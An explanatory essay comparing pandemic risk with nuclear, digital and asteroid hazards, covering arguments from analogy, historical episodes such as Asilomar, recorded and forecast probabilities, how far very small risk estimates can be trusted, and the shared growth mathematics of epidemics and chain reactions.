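# Comparing pandemic risk with nuclear, cyber and asteroid hazards

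## What is being compared, and how an argument from analogy works

Pandemics, nuclear accidents and explosions, large failures of computer systems, and asteroid impacts are low-probability, high-consequence hazards, meaning that a severe event is unlikely in any one year but would do great harm. Such hazards are hard to learn from because they provide few cases, whereas road engineers can study thousands of crashes a year and adjust. So people who worry about one rare catastrophe tend to borrow ideas from another. Since the 1970s, biologists, officials and campaigners have argued that dangerous biology needs something nuclear physics already has, whether a regulator, inspectors or a test ban. Computer scientists took their vocabulary, and later some of their policy ideas, from medicine.

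### The four hazards

A pandemic is an epidemic of an infectious disease that crosses many countries. It can start naturally, when a virus passes from an animal to a person and then between people (spillover). It can also start by accident, when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory, often by infecting someone who works there, or someone can start it deliberately. Nobody is known to have started one deliberately, but the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), describes Seiichi Endo, a graduate-trained virologist who began a biological weapons program for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1990 and reportedly tried to obtain Ebola virus. Governments often cannot tell at first how a pandemic started. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink on Risks from Biological Research*, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued for favouring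 measures that help against all three kinds, such as early detection and good protective equipment. He was warier of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, because scientists may do it to prepare for natural pandemics and raise the risk of accidental and deliberate ones.

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, coordinates the international response to outbreaks. Its main legal instrument, the International Health Regulations (IHR), requires nearly all states to tell the WHO about any outbreak that may threaten other countries. The WHO cannot send investigators into a country without its consent.

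Nuclear hazards come from two different activities, testing weapons and generating power. A government tests a weapon to learn whether a design works, and the explosion may scatter radioactive fallout. A power reactor holds a chain reaction steady to make heat, and the danger is that its operators lose control of it, as they did at Chernobyl in 1986. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, publishes safety standards and runs safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It does not police weapons tests, which come under separate treaties.

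Digital infrastructure also fails in more than one way. Some malicious programs copy themselves from machine to machine. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected devices in more than 150 countries and led Britain's National Health Service to declare a major incident, as Victoria Baines recounts in *Defeating Digital Viruses* (2023). Other outages involve no attacker and nothing that spreads. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because all of them ran the same software. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a component. Only WannaCry spread like a contagion, though headlines describe both events that way.

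Of the four hazards, only asteroids are wholly natural. An object perhaps 20 metres across broke up over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 and injured well over a thousand people, mostly with flying glass. Another, about ten kilometres across, struck Mexico 66 million years ago and probably killed off the dinosaurs. Nuclear and digital hazards are technological, although a storm or an earthquake can set one off. Pandemics can have either kind of origin. The distinction matters because bans, licences and lawsuits act on people. They may restrain a laboratory or a terrorist, but they can reduce the risk from a bat virus only as far as people control their own contact with bats.

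### From source to target

An argument from analogy runs from a case that people understand better, the source, to a case they want to draw a conclusion about, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the bare form:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
2. The source has some further feature, Q.
3. Therefore the target also has Q, or something like it.

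The conclusion of an argument from analogy never follows with certainty, and bad arguments can have the same form as good ones. Counting similarities does not show which arguments are good, because some similarities are irrelevant to Q.

An argument from analogy works when the reason for the conclusion in one case also applies in the other. In a well-known 1932 case, the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A court later extended the rule to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. The rule did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could examine the crane and even knew about the defects. A crane looks more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does, but the decisions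 depended on whether the victim could check for the defect.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse represented an analogy as two columns, one for the source and one for the target, with matching items side by side. The horizontal relations are the likenesses between the columns, and the vertical relations are the connections within each column, especially causal ones. Hesse set three conditions for a good scientific analogy: some likenesses must be observable, the vertical relations must be causal, and no essential feature of the source may turn out to be missing from the target. For example, physicists based an early theory of heat conduction on the flow of fluids. In Hesse's view, the analogy had to be abandoned once they found that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was central to how the fluid theory worked.

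Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks Hesse was broadly right but too strict, because whether a difference is essential depends on what the argument is meant to prove. Bartha therefore starts with the vertical relation and sets two conditions. First, the source must have a clear connection between the shared features and Q, which Bartha calls the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, which means there can be no critical disanalogy, a difference that breaks the connection.

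In arguments about governance, Q is usually "this institution reduces the danger", and the prior association explains why the institution works where it already exists. For example, IAEA accounting works partly because nuclear material comes in quantities that inspectors can weigh. A serious objection to extending it to viruses is that a virus multiplies, so somebody could grow a new stock from a trace while the inventory still balanced. The fact that uranium is a metal and a virus is not doesn't matter, because the accounting does not depend on it.

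### Alarm, explanation and institutional transfer

People make these comparisons for different purposes, some of which require more proof than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists teaching, reasoning about unfamiliar systems, creative discovery and persuasion among the uses of analogy. Three uses matter most in debates about catastrophe.

Raising alarm asks least. The speaker wants the audience to take a danger seriously, and an analogy supports a modest conclusion more easily than a bold one. Esvelt points out that even a relatively mild pandemic virus can kill more people than any nuclear device. On the numbers this holds: countries have reported some seven million deaths from COVID-19 to the WHO, while the Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945. (A war with thousands of warheads would be another matter, and the comparison is with one device.)

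An analogy can help explain a process if the two things compared share a structure. The voltage across a wire equals current times resistance, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals rate of flow times a constant, so a teacher can use water to explain electricity. Epidemics and nuclear chain reactions also share a structure, since both grow when each event causes, on average, more than one further event. A student can learn a lot from this similarity, but not whether epidemics require an agency like the one for atomic energy.

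Institutional transfer, the claim that a rule or body that works for one hazard should be copied for another, is the most demanding kind of argument from analogy, and Esvelt's comparison becomes harder to judge here. He credits international cooperation with keeping nuclear devices and their materials away from terrorists, and notes that the restrictions still let the world enjoy nuclear power. He proposes, among other things, a pandemic test ban, a treaty against experiments that show a virus to be pandemic-capable. Yet he also describes pandemic agents as strategically useless to states, because they spread slowly and kill indiscriminately. This large difference from nuclear weapons should make a treaty easier to agree, since governments give up less by renouncing a weapon they cannot use. But deterrence between rival states, which was so important in the nuclear case, would do little to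 stop the people Esvelt fears most. He estimates that fewer than 15 powerful nations are interested and thinks all of them can be deterred, but he counts more than a thousand "zealots" who want mass death and whom nothing would deter.

*70 Years After Hiroshima* (2015), an essay on the blog Synthesis, rejects the nuclear comparison on other grounds. Governments owned nuclear weapons work outright, on an unprecedented scale, whereas private money has largely paid for commercial biotechnology. If that is right, government ownership did much to make nuclear control possible, and similar controls could fail for biotechnology even if the alarm about it is fully justified.

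### From Asilomar to COVID-19

The nuclear comparison entered molecular biology before the public had heard of genetic engineering. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Paul Berg of Stanford to object to a plan to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a common gut bacterium. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Donald Fredrickson's history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg put off the experiment. Two years later researchers announced that they could splice DNA from different organisms, and colleagues asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the hazards. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined animal-virus DNA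 to other DNA able to copy itself. *Time* magazine's *Doomsday* found only one precedent for such restraint, the physicists who in 1939 asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

About 150 people, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told them that if they could not reach consensus, there was nobody else to turn to. They agreed to resume the work under precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Esvelt, who is wary of complacency, judges that they were right, because recombinant DNA in carefully chosen laboratory constructs posed no risk of spreading by itself. The "pre-Hiroshima" analogy was therefore wrong as a forecast, but it worked as a reason to stop and check.

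The best-known phrase associated with the period, "an atomic bomb hidden away in modern biology", probably dates from later, although Esvelt quotes it as a concern of the 1970s. It comes from MIT's 2019 documentary *From Controversy to Cure*, in which a speaker looks back on the public mood in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on the research. The fear itself was real, and it led to an early attempt at institutional transfer. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill for a national commission on biology analogous to those regulating atomic energy. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the bill died in a House committee partly because two chairmen disliked each other. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the idea was sound.

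Computing borrowed in the other direction, taking terms from biology and medicine. Gregory Benford named a malicious program VIRUS, and its remedy VACCINE, in a 1970 short story. Fred Cohen, in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), dates the first experimental virus to a security seminar on November 3, 1983, when Cohen was a student at the University of Southern California. USC Viterbi reports that his teacher Leonard Adleman suggested the name. Adleman was doing laboratory research on HIV at the time, and told WeLiveSecurity, in *Professor Len Adleman explains computer virus term* (2017), that he was thinking about viruses a lot.

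Cohen used the comparison in all three ways almost at once. It explained how a program that copies itself into other programs can spread through everyone who shares them. It was also frightening, because Cohen asked readers to imagine a disease that infects everyone and kills all its victims at the same moment. And it suggested a defence. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen reasoned that if prevention is infeasible, a cure might be possible, as it is in medicine. The medical analogy raised a good question but could not answer it, because a program, unlike a measles virus, can read its own test result and act on it. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether a program is a virus. Somebody could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and infects others only if the verdict is "not a virus". Either verdict would then be false, so no perfect detector can exist.

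COVID-19 prompted new analogies. In late 2020 one security vendor announced that a "global cyber pandemic" had become a reality. Baines objects that nobody can reliably count cyber-attacks worldwide, so nobody can say whether they amount to a pandemic. She would rather borrow public health's methods than its frightening words. Others have proposed a "cyber CDC", modelled on the US disease control agency. Pandemic policy has drawn on nuclear policy too. Besides Esvelt's test ban, some writers called COVID-19 a "Chernobyl moment" that should lead to nuclear-style inspection and accident reporting. *New Governance Institutions for Pandemic Risk* (Berggruen Institute, 2025) describes a July 2025 workshop where 20 experts met to design a scientific body on pandemic risk, similar in function to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

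### The features that decide whether an institution can travel

These arguments depend mostly on six features. The number of actors determines whether a treaty among governments covers the people who could cause harm. Esvelt estimates that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates have the skills to assemble a virus, though he knew of no credible candidate for a new pandemic. *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, suggests replacing the nuclear term "proliferation" with "diffusion" when discussing biology. An adversary matters because a person can study a safeguard and find a way around it, and visibility matters because inspectors need something to observe.

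The faster a hazard spreads, the less any institution can do after detecting it. Esvelt notes that the Omicron variant infected over a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its sequencing. A system can also tolerate more error when the damage is reversible. *When Biology Becomes Software* (Schneier on Security, 2019) notes that a failed attempt at code crashes a computer, while a failed attempt at altering blood cells could give a patient leukaemia.

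Reporting a disease threat can harm the country that reports it, and this problem deserves more attention than it gets. When southern African scientists warned the world about Omicron, other governments responded by imposing travel bans on the scientists' countries.

| Feature | Pandemics | Nuclear tests and reactors | Digital infrastructure | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors able to cause harm | None needed for spillover; potentially thousands for accident or release | A few states for tests; reactor operators in about 30 countries | Very many attackers, plus any maker of widely used software | None |
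| Adversary | Only in deliberate release | A state that hides a test or diverts material; seldom in reactor accidents | Yes in attacks; no in faulty updates | None |
| Visibility of the dangerous activity | Low: risky experiments resemble ordinary laboratory work | High for most explosions and for power reactors; lower for secret weapons work | Low until somebody finds the flaw or the attack begins | High for large objects that surveys have found; low for many small ones |
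| Speed | Weeks to months | Seconds for an explosion; hours to days for a reactor accident | Minutes to days | Often decades of warning for a tracked object; sometimes none for a small one |
| Reversibility | Low: deaths are final and the virus may stay in circulation | Low: contamination can last for decades | Often high, through repairs and backups, but not for people whom an outage harms | None after impact; deflection may be possible before it |
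| Who pays for reporting | The reporting country, in trade and travel; a laboratory, in reputation | The operator and its government, in money and prestige | The software maker or the victim, in customers and reputation | Almost nobody; the discoverer gains credit |

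## How improbable pandemics are, and how far small probabilities can be trusted

Pandemics are the least improbable of the hazards usually called low-probability. Esvelt, in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, counts five that killed at least a million people, beginning in 1889, 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2019, and puts the rate at three or four a century. So the chance in any one year is 3% or 4%, and a person who lives to 71, the world average, has about a nine in ten chance of seeing at least one. The count is rough, but correcting it would not make pandemics rare. It starts in a pandemic year, which raises the rate a little, and it leaves out HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people, but over decades.

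### Recorded rates

A million deaths is a low threshold for a global catastrophe, so it matters how quickly the probability of a pandemic falls as severity rises. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They measured each epidemic's intensity, defined as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's length in years. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

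Epidemics of very different diseases follow the same curve, which has a fat tail. For severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71, so epidemics at least ten times as intense are only about five times rarer. Human height, by contrast, has a thin tail, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. How often severe epidemics occur also depends on how many epidemics start each year, a number that has varied ninefold over the centuries. At the rate of 2000 to 2019, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once every 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once every 59.

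The paper's headline figure, a 38% chance of living through something like COVID-19, assumes a 100-year life and a pandemic eight times as deadly as the real one. The multiple of eight comes from modelling which suggested that some countries would have lost that many people without lockdowns and contact tracing. With the actual death toll, the same calculation gives more than 80%. Marani and colleagues also calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, which they think environmental change could cause within decades, the wait for another pandemic like that of 1918 would fall to 127 years.

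Marani's team had death tolls for fewer than half of the 395 epidemics, although the curve stayed much the same when they randomly changed each figure by up to 50%. They also excluded every epidemic after 1945, to avoid counting any that vaccines or drugs had ended, so the curve describes disease in a world without most of modern medicine. Just Security's *A Pandemic Isn’t the Only Kind of “Catastrophic Risk”* cites a 2018 study, published by the WHO, that estimated the annual probability of a pandemic like 1918's at 0.5% to 1%, two to four times what Marani's team found.

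A factor of four is tolerable, but a figure Marani and colleagues gave in a conference abstract is much less trustworthy. They extended the tail of the distribution to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and got a recurrence time of under 12,000 years. Nothing in four centuries of records comes near such an event, so the figure depends on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data. The curve can't keep that shape indefinitely, because a tail this fat has no finite average, while an epidemic's death toll is limited by the size of the population.

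Asteroid rates look better founded, although nobody has observed a large impact on Earth. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, generated five million simulated asteroids from a model of the real population and computed their paths over 150 years. Three hit the Earth, or four chances in a billion per object per year. Multiplying that by an estimated 22,800 real objects at least 140 metres across gives 9 chances in 100,000 a year, or one impact every 11,000 years. Three hits is a tiny sample, and one more or fewer would have changed the answer by a third. But two recent studies using other methods found 4 in 100,000, and the astronomer Ernst Öpik reached nearly the same figure in 1958, when astronomers knew of very few such objects. A 1997 estimate was about ten times higher.

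Nugent and colleagues infer from this stability that undiscovered asteroids are "known unknowns", on orbits much like those of the known ones. Objects from other solar systems might be an exception. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *These are NASA's top 5 biggest asteroid threats* gives one impact in 500,000 years for objects over a kilometre across. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites a one in 100 million chance per year of an impact by a body ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs.

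| Event | Chance per year | About once every | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic with a million deaths or more | 3–4% | 25–33 years | Esvelt's count |
| Epidemic as intense as COVID-19 | 1.7% | 59 years | Marani and colleagues |
| Epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% | 400 years | Marani and colleagues |
| Asteroid over 140 metres | 0.004–0.009% | 11,000–25,000 years | Nugent and colleagues |
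| Asteroid over 1 kilometre | 0.0002% | 500,000 years | BBC Sky at Night Magazine |
| Asteroid of 10 kilometres | 0.000001% | 100 million years | Kent |

Even a repeat of the 1918 pandemic is about 30 to 60 times more likely than an impact by a 140-metre asteroid. That ratio understates the difference in the risk of a deadly event, because many impacts of that size would hit ocean or empty land and kill nobody. Ordinary pandemics are more likely still, so preparing for one is more like flood defence than asteroid defence.

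The records for the other hazards are less informative. Nuclear power has had two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about seventy years. That rate is close to the rate of million-death pandemics, though the accidents caused far fewer deaths. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but 81 years without an event only rules out a yearly chance above about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. Nobody has a usable rate for digital failures, partly because the systems change faster than a record can build up.

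### Forecasts of engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics have no recorded rate, so estimates of their probability have to rely on people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute collected such judgements from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had proved accurate at short-range prediction, and 80 experts on various risks to debate one another in teams. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the organisers asked the most extreme biological questions in private surveys rather than in the open debate, in case the written reasoning spread dangerous ideas.

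The median forecasts for the period up to 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% within five years | 3.6% | 8.1% |
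| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters and experts disagree mostly about the most extreme outcomes. Their estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill 1% of people differ by a factor of two or three, while their estimates of the chance that one will kill nearly everybody differ by a factor of a hundred. Superforecasters thought an engineered pandemic that killed at least 1% of people would almost always stop well short of extinction, but the experts' medians imply that about one in ten would not.

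*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, by the economist Matt Clancy (2024), shows how much depends on this. Clancy weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will equip terrorists. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly risk of death 20 times as high as the superforecasters' did, and a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high. In one version of the model, the experts' numbers make faster science undesirable for anyone who values humanity's future at more than a century of present welfare, while the superforecasters' numbers make it desirable unless the future is worth enormously more than that. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

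Track records don't settle which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well. Only 14 participants counted as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and just seven answered the final survey on catastrophe and extinction. The organisers had recruited partly among people who already worked on existential risk. *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* argues that nobody should base a view on such a small and selected group, which seems right for the 1% extinction figure in particular.

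The experts' forecasts also seem hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity, some 80 million people, by the same date. Accidents could explain part of the difference. Williams suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each possible cause of disaster.

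Other published estimates vary just as widely. Williams lists several for the worst outcomes within about a century, ranging from 0.01% to the 3.3% given by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, though the outcomes differ slightly. For natural pandemics, the forecasters at least had a base rate to debate. Most teams put the historical chance of a pathogen killing over 1% of people at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would mean 20% to 24% by 2100, then lowered their estimates heavily because of vaccines, antibiotics and surveillance.

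A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts about a smaller and nearer event, a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. Their estimates therefore imply that the higher figure applied from the start, unless safeguards lowered it. In a related scenario where AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, they thought safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

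### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Sometimes there is no record or panel of forecasters to consult, only a theoretical argument that the disaster cannot happen. In 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to work out how an atomic bomb might behave, and Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the heat released might make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction could spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the matter to Arthur Compton, who was overseeing the work. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely.

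Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later worked through the problem in detail at Los Alamos. A fire spreads only if the burning region gains heat faster than it loses it, and they calculated that hot air would radiate heat away faster than nitrogen fusion could supply it, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. Bethe regarded the question as closed, but others were less sure. Before the first test, in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would burn. When the flash lasted longer than James Conant expected, he thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

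The 1946 written report gives no numerical probability. Kent notes that its authors thought an unlimited reaction unreasonable to expect, but admitted a "distant probability" that it might spread in some more complicated way. They called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Yet in 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. When Kent asked about this in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

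Bethe was right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but physicists at the same laboratory later underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb. They expected four to eight megatons, but the test on March 1, 1954, produced fifteen because their model had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. First-rate scientists who knew the stakes made both calculations, and nobody could have told from their confidence alone which one contained the mistake.

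### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this problem into a formula. A report that gives the probability of a disaster really gives it on the condition that the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and read the vertical bar as "given that". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A)

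Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. Suppose also that if this argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million, to the total risk. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Revising the report's estimate to one in a trillion would barely change that total, but halving the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it.

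An error rate of one in a thousand is a fair assumption for scientific work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and most errors never lead to a retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives are at stake. The paper divides possible faults into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The yield prediction for the Castle Bravo nuclear test was wrong because of its model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.

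A mistake in an argument can generally make a risk look too high as easily as too low, but when the stated figure is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. One objection to this view is that no argument is ever certain, so nothing could ever be called safe. Ord and colleagues answer that independent arguments reduce the doubt, because all of them would have to fail together. For asteroid rates, for example, surveys, population models and orbit calculations made decades apart agree fairly well. The physicists had much less independent support when they argued about nitrogen. The formula would not forbid dropping a pencil, because not dropping it is as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel.

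The weak part of the formula is P(X|not-A), because there is usually no evidence for its value. A flaw in the proof that air cannot burn would not make air likely to burn, and many flawed papers reach true conclusions. If P(X|not-A) is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to two in a billion. The formula therefore shows which estimate needs to be justified, but it can't supply the true risk.

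Possible errors in reasoning matter little for estimates of ordinary pandemics, because a small correction barely changes a yearly chance of 3%, but they matter a lot when an event is said to be nearly impossible. Superforecasters put the risk of extinction by a natural pathogen at 0.0018%. If there is a 1% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk of extinction in that case is 1%, the total risk is more than six times their estimate. The same problem applies to a laboratory's calculation that an escape is extremely unlikely.

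### How small is small enough

Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Theory gave strong reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that did not rest on theory alone, and noted that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions, yet the Moon and the stars survive. One group concluded that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was below two in 100 million, and called that a safe and stringent limit. Kent asked what level of risk anyone should accept, and found that the physicists involved had hardly considered the question.

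Kent multiplied this limit by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most cautious limit allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. That group's first draft had described a risk of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but the group withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called Kent's multiplication "absurd".

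The limits are the highest risks that the evidence left open, not estimates of the danger, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent claims that anyone who relies on a limit alone must be willing to go ahead even if the risk is as high as the limit allows.

For comparison, Kent used Britain's rules for nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until the most exposed people faced less than one chance in a million a year, from accidents that might typically kill about five. Killing everyone alive would be roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent rule would allow a chance of no more than 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Counting future generations lowers that limit to 10⁻²².

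These numbers are hard to use. By Ord and colleagues' formula, even if one safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster when an argument is flawed would have to be below one in 100 billion to meet the 10⁻¹⁵ limit, and nobody could show that. Kent concedes that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, and that strict limits might stop some experiments. The more practical proposal is to agree on acceptable limits before an experiment is due, and to involve experts who have no stake in it.

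Kent also rejects what physicists called the asteroid test, the idea that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, because an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that everyone dies anyway. The same objection would apply if someone argued that a small pandemic risk from research is negligible beside the three or four pandemics that nature causes each century.

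A 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 300 expected deaths a year, compared with Kent's 120 over a decade. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that certain advances in AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Reviewers gave similar medians with wide uncertainty. Both figures are judgements, but even if either were several times too high, the danger would not be negligible.

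### The tragedy of the uncommons

If the expected losses are so large, it is odd that governments do so little about them. The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) offers an explanation in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. In the tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another cow. But they can see the grass disappearing, and societies have often learned from such experience to cooperate. Wiener argues that rare catastrophes provide no such experience. People neglect what they can't recall, and very large death tolls numb them. The threat of punishment also deters less, because a big enough disaster may destroy the courts or bankrupt whoever caused it. Wiener therefore expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern, and thinks the inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty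 is.

This fits asteroids and nuclear war well, but it doesn't obviously fit pandemics, since nearly every adult remembers one. *Pandemic apathy* makes this point about the years after COVID-19, when repeated attempts to get a serious prevention programme through the US Congress failed. The disaster was recent and had touched everyone, so on Wiener's account people should have overreacted, as Americans arguably did to terrorism after 2001. The essay suggests other causes: COVID-19 had no villain, better ventilation is dull, and most people would rather not think about the subject again. Politicians also reportedly told one person who works on pandemics that preventing one would earn them no credit, a reason that would apply however common pandemics were.

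Experience with past outbreaks can also lead people to underestimate pandemic risk. SARS and MERS killed nearly 800 people each before health authorities contained them, and the 2009 influenza killed far fewer than predicted. Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020) suggests that such episodes gave policymakers a false sense of security.

Wiener's theory probably holds for the pandemics that worry Esvelt most. Hardly anyone alive remembers the 1918 pandemic, and nobody has seen an engineered one. COVID-19 killed less than 1% of the people it infected, and supplies of food, water and power continued. Governments can learn from it how to run a testing programme or buy vaccines, and can compare their results with those of their neighbours, but they cannot learn whether power stations would stay staffed during a pandemic that killed half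 of those infected.

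## Chain reactions, epidemics and computer worms as growth processes

An outbreak becomes a pandemic only if it keeps growing, and whether it can grow depends mostly on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. Nuclear engineers use a close counterpart, the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of fissions that each fission causes in the next generation of a chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Many of these neutrons escape or end up in other material, so k can be above or below 1.

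### Growth from one generation to the next

One case leads on average to R cases in the next generation, R² in the one after that, and Rⁿ after n generations. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text on Canadian power reactors, uses the same formula for reactor power, P = P₀kᴺ, where P₀ is the starting power, k corresponds to R, and N is the number of generations. Over ten generations, 100 new cases per generation become about 260 if R is 1.1 and about 35 if R is 0.9. Engineers call a reactor with k exactly 1 "critical", meaning only that its power is steady.

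A process below the threshold dies out, but not always quickly. If R is less than 1, one introduction leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, including the first. That is two cases at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. Similarly, a shut-down reactor multiplies stray neutrons more strongly as k approaches 1. So if an animal virus starts to cause longer chains of infection in people, its R may be rising towards 1, even though it has not yet caused an epidemic.

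To turn generations into time, one also needs the generation interval, T, the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics* sets out the simplest version, in which every interval has the same length. Then R = e^(rT), where r is the growth rate, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. Combining the two gives:

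doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln R

With R = 2.5 and a five-day interval, roughly the values for early COVID-19, cases double every 3.8 days. If distancing brings R down to 1.2, cases still grow but take 19 days to double.

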